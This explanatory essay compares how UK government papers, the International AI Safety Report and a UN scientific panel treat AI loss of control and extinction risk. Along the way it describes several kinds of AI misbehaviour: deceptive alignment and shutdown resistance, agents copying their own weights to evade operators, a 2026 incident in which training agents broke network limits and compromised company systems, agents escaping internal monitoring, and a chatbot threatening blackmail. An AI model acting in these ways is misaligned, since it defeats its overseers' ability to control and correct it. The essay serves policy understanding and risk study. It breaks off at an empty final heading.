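# How government and international reports have treated AI loss of control and human extinction

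## The reports, who wrote them and the terms they use

In writing about AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and have no easy way to regain control. Bengio notes in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry in the early days of computing. Governments took it up only later, and since 2023 a small set of official documents has dealt with how people might lose control of advanced AI, how bad the result could be, and whether the worst case is human extinction.

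Governments agreed on the text of only one document introduced here, the Bletchley Declaration. The rest are staff papers or expert assessments, and each includes a statement that its contents are not the official position of any government. So a headline like "thirty governments warn of extinction" is almost certainly wrong, even if it is based on a real sentence in one of these documents.

### The papers for the Bletchley summit

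On 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a set of background papers, two of which are relevant to loss of control. The main one was a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. According to its opening note, the paper is neither a government policy position nor the view of the eight experts who reviewed it and "only provided comments for consideration". The reviewers included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the prospect of an AI takeover very seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent sceptic of such forecasts.

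What the government did conclude in the paper was modest, namely that AI risk needs more research. It acknowledged that some experts think the risks overstated. It also named an "overarching risk", and this was neither extinction nor loss of control but a collapse of trust in the technology that would cost future generations its benefits. (Anyone comparing exact wording should know that the online version carries an update date of 28 April 2025.)

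The second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, the civil service unit that gives ministers scientific advice. Its staff read the literature and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, then wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 that policymakers could use to test their plans. The paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy" at the top of the page. The label is especially important here because the annex contains the often-quoted sentence that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an "existential threat" from future AI. It immediately adds that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

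The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. It has no legal force, but governments agreed to its wording, which is not true of either UK paper.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The UK government started the work, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had earlier been one of the discussion paper's eight reviewers.

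According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition under the chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel of government and international nominees, to senior advisers including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Narayanan, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

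The AI report's writers have full discretion over its content, and the government nominees give only technical feedback. The report is usually compared with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve that panel's summary for policymakers line by line, while no government has a veto over the AI report. Its findings are therefore what a group of scientists thought the literature supported, without diplomatic bargaining, and no government has committed itself to any of them.

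The writers also make no policy recommendations, apparently because those who commissioned the report asked them not to. Bengio says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report makes none "as requested".

The report's independence from governments has limits. The UK's AI institute provides much of the secretariat, the Crown owns the copyright, and the 2025 edition has a number in a UK government department's research series. Bengio thanked the UK for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence". On that edition's advisory panel, the American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the British nominee was a department's chief scientific adviser, while the Spanish and South Korean nominees came from research institutions. None of this is evidence of interference, but it does mean that "independent experts" describes the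 people who wrote the report better than it describes everyone on the contributors' list.

The 2025 disclaimer says that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The 2026 disclaimer says only that the report does not "necessarily" represent their views. Both disclaimers nonetheless give the chair ultimate responsibility for the report.

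There have been three editions so far. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024) drew on 75 experts, including nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and appeared in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full report came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. It drew on 96 experts, and the OECD joined the nominating bodies. The second full report came out in February 2026 for the summit in India. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but not from the United States.

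AI advanced faster than new editions could be published. Work on the first full report stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten every earlier system on several hard benchmarks. Bengio added a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. In October and November 2025, between editions, the team published two shorter Key Updates, the first on capabilities and what they imply for risk, the second on technical safeguards. The 2026 edition rests on evidence published before December 2025, so the "current" systems it discusses are the models of late 2025. No later edition or Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

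The second full report is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues confined it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the earlier treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Their stated reasons were that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, in particular a new scientific panel at the United Nations, were going to cover the broader social effects. Loss of control was one of thirteen risks with its own section in 2025 and one of eight in 2026. Its greater prominence comes from the narrower scope and is not in itself a sign that the experts had become more worried.

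### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They come from all the UN's regions and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel is meant to write annual reports and shorter thematic briefs that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. It covers only non-military uses of AI, and its findings don't need UN approval.

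The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up loss of control in its first publication, despite the division of labour envisaged in the 2026 edition. The panel launched the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, according to the report's page. The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers the subject only briefly, listing loss of control among the prominent alignment risks, alongside bias, deception and sycophancy, and warning in the summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The members declared a "broad consensus" on the findings, but none had to endorse every point.

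The second publication, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is entirely about loss of control. It appeared on 21 September 2026 as an advance unedited version. It examines an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents under training and testing at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it made no recommendations. Its next annual report is due in time for a second UN dialogue in May 2027.

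The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report share several people, which partly explains why they agree when they do. Bengio leads or co-leads both. The UN panel's members include Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's 2025 advisory panel; Hoda Heidari, one of the 2025 report's writers; and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to both full editions of the report. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the report's advisory panel in 2025, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, and many of the UN panel's members have no such link to the report.

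### What the terms mean

The UK papers are about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that was frontier AI in 2023 may therefore no longer be. The International AI Safety Report uses the wider term "general-purpose AI" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It gives the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3 as examples, whereas the UK government excluded DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold from frontier AI as too narrow. The difference matters little for loss of control, because the systems at issue are the most capable general-purpose ones, which both terms cover.

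The definition of loss of control has changed. In 2025 Bengio described scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the relevant chapter of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the first half of this definition but described regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

The 2025 definition depends on whether anyone can see a way to regain control, while the 2026 definition depends on how much regaining it would cost. Suppose engineers could stop a runaway system only by shutting down most of the world's cloud computing. This case arguably falls outside the 2025 definition, because the way to regain control is clear, but it meets the 2026 definition because the shutdown would be ruinously expensive. An incident that baffled everyone for a week until somebody found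 a cheap fix might have counted in 2025, at least for that week, but would not count in 2026. Little should be concluded from the change, which looks more like uneven redrafting than a considered change of position, because the executive summary of the 2026 edition still has the phrase "no clear path".

The UN panel's definition is looser than either. The press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition doesn't require the situation to last, so an agent that slips its restrictions for a few days could be a case of loss of control, and the summer's events at OpenAI come close to being one. Under the 2026 report's definition they were not, because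 people stopped the activity at a bearable cost. The panel calls the gravest outcomes "severe" loss of control, and a reader who misses the adjective will think the two bodies disagree more than they do.

Bengio also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The terms are not settled, and other researchers make a related distinction between sudden "decisive" scenarios and gradual "accumulative" ones.

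Most of the official analysis is about active loss of control. The 2026 edition limits its loss-of-control chapter to the active form in a footnote, and refers readers interested in the passive form to a chapter on human autonomy, which covers part of it. The chapter's finding that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control therefore applies only to the active form, because it refers to capabilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. Passive loss of control requires only systems good enough that people prefer to rely on them.

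Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Whose intentions count depends on the context, and those intentions may conflict with each other. Both full editions give the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose one of its users, although nobody had designed or asked it to. Misalignment is common, and most cases, like this one, fall far short of loss of control. It matters because a capable system that is misaligned enough might resist correction. The definition concerns behaviour and does not imply that the system is conscious. Bengio and colleagues are not quite consistent here, since they sometimes write that misaligned systems have "goals" and sometimes only that they have a propensity to behave in certain ways. The second usage is safer because it describes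 something an outside observer can test.

The official documents use "existential risk" more loosely than any other term. In philosophy, where Nick Bostrom popularised it, it means a threat of human extinction or of a comparably drastic and permanent loss for humanity. The UK government's Annex A uses the phrase "existential threat" in a summary that doesn't define it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no glossary entry for "existential risk" and refers more concretely to outcomes "as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", to which "some experts give credence". Marginalisation would presumably count as existential if it were permanent, so an existential threat is not always a threat to everyone's life. An existential threat from AI also doesn't always involve losing control of it. The sentence in Annex A covers future AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately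 controlled", and a human is still in charge when AI is misused.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face between acting on a possible danger before the evidence is strong and waiting for better evidence. Bengio wrote in 2025 that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that early action can entrench interventions that don't work or do harm. They also gave the dilemma as a reason for narrowing the report's scope, since it is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. Loss of control is one of the clearest cases, because they call its "likelihood, nature, and timing" unusually ambiguous.

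The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted the phrase in July 2026 but changed the emphasis. Its executive summary describes the problem as needing evidence that might come only when it is too late to act, and leaves out the harm of regulating badly. A later chapter partly restores that point by saying that decisions taken now would have "insufficient scientific grounding". The summary reads much more like an argument for acting early than the 2025 original did.

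## How the reports say loss of control could happen and lead to extinction

### People handing over control, and AI systems taking it

In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government described two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, people hand over more and more important decisions until they can no longer easily take them back. In the second, AI systems try to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The first makes the second easier, because a system that already makes many important decisions has less control left to gain.

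In the first route, people gradually hand control to AI, without AI having to resist anyone. Organisations already use systems that cause unintended harm, such as recommendation algorithms that push people towards extremist content and medical algorithms that recommend the wrong prescriptions. They keep using these systems because they are cheaper than people or do the job at least as well. As AI improves, competition gives everyone more reason to delegate, and people tend to trust automated advice more than they should. Eventually, so much of the economy depends on AI that putting people back in charge becomes very expensive. It may also be dangerous if AI has changed a system in ways nobody fully understands. Society could then move against its own long-term interests, even if no developer wants that. The government compared this to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many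 people recognise the problem.

An AI system would take the second route only if it were both disposed to reduce human control and capable of doing so despite countermeasures. A person could give it that disposition, for instance a terrorist or someone who regards advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. The disposition could also come from goals that developers never intended, because reducing human control would help achieve many different goals. The relevant capabilities the government named were manipulation, hacking, and the ability to survive and copy itself online. AI in 2023 was almost entirely confined to computers, so it would have had to act through people or software.

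To cause a catastrophe, an AI with both would also have to be given, or gain, some control over systems with large effects, "such as military or financial systems". A state could meet this condition itself by putting AI in charge of weapons. The government called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Its account mentions outcomes that could be permanent and catastrophic, but not extinction.

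### Three pathways and a scenario for 2030

The UK government discussed existential risk directly in Annex A. To pose such a risk, an AI model would need some control over weapons, financial systems or the like, and it would have to manipulate them while defeating whatever people did to stop it. The harm could be indirect, for example through a war that the model's actions set off, or it could be a side effect of something else the model was doing.

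The annex lists three pathways that other researchers had proposed:

- **Misalignment.** A highly autonomous, self-improving system that can get things done in the physical world pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off.
- **Single point of failure.** One company gets so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the models that do. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways.
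- **Overreliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend on it irreversibly without fully understanding it, and they cannot contain the failures.

Of the three pathways, only misalignment requires the AI to resist correction. Yet according to the annex's summary, an existential threat would need systems that can avoid being switched off. That fits overreliance badly, because people may be able to switch the system off but depend on it too much to do so. Someone who reads only the summary will overestimate how much an AI must resist human control to pose the danger.

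The International AI Safety Report later covered the single point of failure under market concentration instead of loss of control, in both the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and the 2025 edition. The interim report gives the example of several banks that rely on the same model, make similar choices and destabilise the markets.

"Advanced AI on a knife edge" is the closest to loss of control of the annex's five scenarios for 2030. A large company releases a system that it describes as artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support this. The system plans over many steps with little or no oversight, and people have connected it to robots. Cautious tests suggest that it may be able to improve itself. It passes every agreed check, but the evaluators aren't sure they can rely on the results, since it may have recognised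 the tests and hidden something. Some researchers fear uncontrolled development of superintelligence. Meanwhile, most people are happy with their AI assistants, and the economy is starting to grow faster.

The scenario ends before any catastrophe and leaves policymakers to work out how to prevent existential risks "if society becomes dependent on such a system". It isn't a forecast, and the UK government deliberately left new government interventions out of all five scenarios.

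"Unpredictable advanced AI", another of the five scenarios, looks more accurate so far. In it, open-source agents of the late 2020s hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks. The agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did something similar, although they came from a leading company, unlike those in the scenario.

### How an AI system could acquire the wrong goals

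The UK papers treat unintended goals as an unsolved technical problem and explain little about where they come from. Bengio discussed their origins in the 2025 report. He first distinguished cases where somebody designs or instructs an AI system to undermine control from cases where nobody does. Researchers have mostly studied the unintended kind. The intended kind may require only one person to tell a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Bengio quoted a founding figure of modern machine learning who said "we should not resist succession" by AI, but he found little evidence about how many people would act on such a view. The 2026 edition omits the quotation and adds another possible motive, that people who become attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions.

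For the unintended kind, Bengio described two main causes of misalignment. One is goal misspecification, in which the feedback or other training inputs fail to capture what the developers want. In one experiment, people with limited time rated summaries that an AI had written. Training on their ratings made the summaries more convincing but less accurate, and the AI began to include fake quotations that the raters believed. This could happen without any wish to deceive on the AI's part, because the raters rewarded summaries that looked right and didn't have time to tell whether they were.

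The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded a simple game-playing AI for picking up a coin, which at first always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. This is worrying because the AI could still navigate the game, which shows that a system can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. However, this AI was a narrow system, and Bengio acknowledged that there was little evidence that misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

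The worst version of this involves situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise, among other things, that it is being tested. Bengio compared such a model to a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa, and which learns to stay off only when the owner is home. An AI system might likewise learn to behave well only when it is observed. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and by 2025 they had studied it mainly in artificial set-ups.

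It isn't clear that these problems get worse as AI improves. More capable systems find more loopholes in their training, and complex work is harder for people to judge. But a wider range of training examples usually reduces misgeneralisation, AI can help people give better feedback, and human feedback has already made models much less likely to produce offensive text.

### Why the wrong goals might lead to resistance

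Wrong goals alone don't explain why an AI system might resist control, because the system could simply be useless, like the AI that ran to where the coin used to be. The further argument is that an overseer who can interrupt a capable system might stop it from achieving its goal, so the system can achieve the goal more reliably if it evades the overseer. This holds for nearly any goal, including harmless ones. The 2025 report gives the example of a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, even though it doesn't fear death, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

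Some researchers have made the argument mathematically. In their models, most of the ways a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training lead it to undermine control or seek power. "Most" here means a share of the possibilities, which is easy to confuse with a probability. If 90 out of 100 possible goals would lead to resistance, the chance of resistance is 90% only if training is equally likely to produce each goal, and developers train systems to make some goals more likely than others.

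Bengio made this objection himself. He wrote that some of the key models "wrongly assume" that all ways of generalising are equally likely, and that many of them depend on the concept of an AI system's goals, which nobody understands well or can observe directly in today's AI systems. He concluded that if training gives a capable system the wrong goals, they will disproportionately be goals that lead it to undermine control. The mathematics doesn't show how often training gives systems the wrong goals.

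The 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was more sceptical. It noted that most of the research assumed an AI system's goal is chosen at random, although developers have a lot of influence over which goals a system acquires. It also cited philosophical work suggesting that some of the predicted behaviours don't follow even from a random goal. It judged that one mathematical result and some early experiments gave only weak support to the predictions under more realistic conditions. The 2025 report omitted the philosophical objection.

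The 2026 International AI Safety Report also omits the mathematical argument and the examples of the coffee machine and the dog. It keeps the coin example and the claim that a misaligned system might resist shutdown so that it can keep pursuing its goal. The loss-of-control chapter now relies much more on experiments, which is probably an improvement, but the 2025 edition better explains why a misaligned system would fight its overseers instead of just making mistakes.

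### Which capabilities would matter

Each document lists capabilities that could help an AI system escape control, and the lists overlap a good deal. In the table, "yes" means the capability is on the document's list itself, sometimes under a different name.

| Capability | Annex A (2023) | Interim report (2024) | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning autonomously | yes | yes | yes | yes |
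| Copying itself | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evading oversight | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Situational awareness | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Persuasion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception | no | no | yes | yes |
| Inferring what people believe and want | no | no | yes | yes |
| Improving itself or developing other AI | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hacking | no | yes | yes | no |
| General research and development | no | no | yes | no |
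| Cooperating with other AI systems | yes | no | no | no |

The 2025 list has ten capabilities and the 2026 list has seven. Bengio and colleagues call the 2026 list non-exhaustive, so its shorter length doesn't mean they had ruled three out. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they mention offensive capabilities that could stop people from regaining control, and AI research that could speed everything up. Experts have never agreed on which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control.

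However, the cuts change the list's emphasis. They remove hacking and general research, which are among the abilities a system would need to do great damage. Most of the remaining abilities help it avoid being noticed or stopped. The 2026 list is therefore more useful for thinking about how people might lose control than about what might happen to them afterwards.

Cooperation between AI systems appears only in Annex A, and perhaps later reports should have kept it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the OpenAI agents in the 2026 incident communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate.

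### Where the system runs

In 2025 Bengio asked whether AI systems would have the capabilities needed for active loss of control and whether they would use them, with the qualification that a system with weak safeguards and access to critical infrastructure would need less capability to escape control. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues made the deployment environment a third factor, alongside capabilities and propensity, and wrote that all three would have to be present. They divided the deployment environment into criticality (how important the systems are that the AI interacts with), access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it is authorised to do).

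They briefly compared an AI system on cloud computing infrastructure with a customer service chatbot. In a hypothetical extension of this comparison, the same misaligned model does both jobs and tends to continue a task after people tell it to stop.

On the cloud platform, criticality is high because many other services run there. The model has access to the internet and the platform's tools, and permission to run code and start new machines. If it could get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could copy them to a new machine and keep running after the operators shut down the original. The operators would then have to find the copy, and they couldn't turn off the platform without hurting everyone else who uses it.

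As a chatbot, the model answers questions about late parcels. Little depends on it, and it can look up orders and write replies but can't run code or open accounts. If it refused to stop, the result would be little more than an irritating conversation. Its one other channel is the conversation itself. Bengio and colleagues count personalised conversation as a form of access, because a system can act through the people it talks to. To escape, the chatbot would have to persuade someone to help it or find a flaw in the software around it.

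The model is equally misaligned in both jobs, so people can reduce the danger without solving alignment. This particular plan fails if the operators withdraw the cloud agent's permission to start new machines. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar scheme based on deployment context, affordances (roughly, access) and permissions. It focuses on these because researchers understand too little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. It recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires, but warns that a very advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. Bengio and colleagues also expect companies to be tempted to skimp on such limits when they are expensive or slow to develop.

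Bengio used almost the same three factors again in September 2026, as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He said researchers had long warned about "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it", and that all three had come together in a real system that summer. The 2026 edition had referred to environments in which people deploy AI, but OpenAI was still training and testing these agents. His broader wording is better because a developer's own test systems can evidently be such an environment.

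Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight and object that the panel treated it mainly as a failure of alignment. The panel did call neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but considered the agents' behaviour the graver concern. The two explanations are compatible. If loss of control requires all three factors, better oversight could have prevented the incident even though the agents were misaligned.

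### What happened to passive loss of control

In 2023, the UK government described two ways humans could lose control of AI, the first of which was handing over decisions to it. The International AI Safety Report 2025 calls this passive loss of control and covers it in a paragraph and part of a diagram. It then turns to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and says more researchers discuss this form. The 2026 edition mentions the passive form only in a footnote.

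The footnote refers readers to the chapter on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings are relevant because people who lose their skills or stop checking make poor overseers. But the UK paper's argument was about whole economies becoming too dependent on AI to take back control. The chapter comes closest to that argument when Bengio and colleagues suggest that the effects on individuals could add up and cross some threshold for society, an idea they call "highly speculative".

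The account of active loss of control keeps part of the old argument. In 2025, Bengio blamed competitive pressure for excessive delegation, and in 2026 the same pressure is described as a push to deploy AI in sensitive places with too few limits. In effect, people's willingness to delegate has become one of the conditions for an AI system to take control.

### From lost control to extinction

The official documents explain how people could lose control of an AI system much better than they explain how that could lead to extinction. Bengio conceded this in 2025, writing that researchers had laid out pathways to catastrophe only "in broad strokes" for both active and passive loss of control.

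Extinction would require a system that stays out of control, gets hold of something that can kill on an enormous scale, and uses it in a way that leaves no survivors, whether deliberately or as a side effect. The UK papers address the second requirement when they mention weapons. They also mention financial systems, but a financial collapse would be very unlikely to kill everyone. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* comes closest to describing a motive and a means. It cites scenarios in which AI agents harm people who are obstacles to their goals. The means are capabilities such as hacking and persuasion, and scientific knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The report stresses that these scenarios are hypothetical, and it doesn't follow any of them through to the end.

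In the 2025 edition, Bengio cited researchers who compare humanity's possible fate with that of other species, which human control over the environment has threatened. The comparison shows that a more capable species can endanger others without hating them, because it wants the same land or doesn't notice. But it is weak evidence that AI would do the same, because it assumes that AI systems would have as much power over people as people have over other species, which is most of what has to be shown.

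Bengio balanced this by comparing loss of control to the spread of computer viruses, as the interim report had done. Viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without the internet collapsing, so a permanent loss of control need not end in catastrophe. But a virus doesn't make long-term plans or work out how to get round the people trying to remove it. Researchers worry about those abilities in advanced AI, so the comparison offers little reassurance about highly capable agents.

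Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction in their taxonomy. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and only this category includes extinction. The 2026 edition's definition, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, seems to cover both. An event could therefore meet that definition even if nearly everyone survived.

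The writers also changed how they described a well-known public statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers and developers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024 they noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. In 2025 Bengio wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign. Both may be true, but people could also have signed because they feared engineered pandemics, so the signatures are not evidence that loss of control in particular could lead to extinction.

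The 2026 chapter has no discussion of consequences like the one in the 2025 edition. It omits both comparisons, the public statement and the admission about broad strokes. It keeps the phrase "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" and still notes that some experts find extinction plausible and others don't. But it doesn't explain how extinction would come about, and it no longer mentions that people could lose control of an AI system without a catastrophe.

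## Why experts disagree and what the evidence shows

### How the documents word the disagreement

The official accounts of loss of control describe expert opinion on its likelihood in words rather than percentages, and the wording varies from one document to the next.

| Document | Wording | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper (2023) | "hypothetical and hotly disputed" | Catastrophic loss of control |
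| Annex A (2023) | "insufficient evidence to rule out" | An existential threat from future AI |
| Interim report (2024) | "highly contentious" | The overall likelihood of extreme control failures |
| 2025 edition | "implausible", "likely" or "modest-likelihood" | Active loss of control in the next several years |
| 2026 edition | "implausible", or likely enough to "merit attention" | Severe loss of control, with no period given |

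The UK government wrote in its discussion paper that many experts thought the likelihood very low, and that many were concerned that a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility. Because it used "many" for both groups, a reader can't tell which view is more common.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 described three camps. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity made it worth attention. The 2026 edition merged the last two camps, so readers can no longer tell whether any experts consider loss of control likely. It also dropped the time limit, so someone who thinks loss of control is implausible before 2030 but likely by 2060 would move from the doubters to the worried without changing their mind. Later in the same chapter, the 2026 edition divides experts by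 whether they find extinction plausible, which is a low bar because many people would call a 1% chance plausible.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, quotes the three-camp wording as evidence that experts disagree. Bengio is also the agenda's first author, so the two documents aren't independent surveys of the field.

### What "cannot be ruled out" means

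The UK government's sentence about an existential threat in Annex A asserts that nobody has shown the threat to be impossible, without asserting that anybody has shown it to be real. It implies no particular probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept it, as could someone who puts it at one in two.

The annex's notes define existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", so the term also covers outcomes that most people would survive. According to the summary, many experts consider the existential threat "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the annex's probability yardstick. But the main text has "very low likelihood", which few people would use for a 10–20% chance of catastrophe. "Highly unlikely" probably has its ordinary meaning in the summary, so it would be a mistake to quote 10–20% as the experts' estimate.

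Bengio used a similar phrase in 2025 but attached a condition. He said it was impossible to rule out that AI would gain the capabilities for loss of control within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower. The condition makes the claim more useful, because readers know to watch the pace of progress. The claim is also narrower, because it concerns only what AI systems could do.

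### The works cited on each side

In its discussion paper, the UK government cited one magazine article for the view that the likelihood is very low, or that the subject distracts from present harms. The article was "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" (2023), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and the government also cited it for doubts about whether anyone can assess such scenarios. For the opposing view, it cited warnings from Hinton and Bengio, a news report about Russell, and the 2023 public statement on extinction, which more than 100 AI professors had signed.

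The 2026 edition lists more references for each view. The six it cites for the plausibility of extinction include *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and others; a taxonomy of risks by Andrew Critch and Russell; and a RAND Corporation study of extinction risk. It cites four for the opposite view, including an analysis of the language of AI "hype" and an article from a journal of medical ethics. The other two are studies of scepticism: a survey of it by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, and a philosophical analysis of popular arguments against existential risk by Torben Swoboda and colleagues. Yampolskiy is one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field, and one of Swoboda's co-authors, Carina Prunkl, was a lead writer of the 2026 edition.

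So the doubters are poorly represented. None of the four references is by Narayanan or his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, although both contributed to the report and are better known for their doubts than anyone on the list.

### The doubters' case and the replies

One argument is that AI may never develop the necessary capabilities. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023. Language models did worse when researchers reworded familiar questions, which suggested that they were relying on memorisation, and the UK government noted in Annex A that many of those predicting artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still cited a finding that such rewording could lower reasoning models' scores by as much as 65%.

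The argument is much weaker now. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, while the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) in "ARC-AGI-3". By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Benchmark scores don't guarantee similar performance in the real world, but for most of the abilities on the reports' lists, it has become hard to defend the claim that AI will never have them.

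A second group of doubters accepts that AI may gain these capabilities but expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it gets far. People noticed and stopped most failures so far, which fits this view. Others reply that monitoring has to keep working as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (October 2026) that agents could escape parts of the monitoring OpenAI used internally. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring, which also shows that outside checks can improve oversight.

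Bender and others object that nobody can test hypothetical scenarios about systems that don't exist. This is an equally good objection to confident predictions of doom and to confident reassurance, because nobody can show that an untestable scenario is either likely or very unlikely. Researchers can, however, test parts of the scenario, such as whether a model can copy itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, questions how well they do this. It compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach apes language, a field in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. The 2026 edition cites the paper when it calls for more rigorous methods.

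The last argument is that talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. This could be true even if the risk of extinction were high, so it isn't evidence about the risk. The UK government sensibly replied that reducing today's risks is good preparation for some future ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks for unpredictable ones would be inefficient. That answers the argument for measures like testing and incident reporting, which help with both, but experts and officials still have to divide their time between the two. When the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, it dropped bias and privacy, among other subjects, which is roughly what the critics had predicted.

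### Disagreement among the contributors

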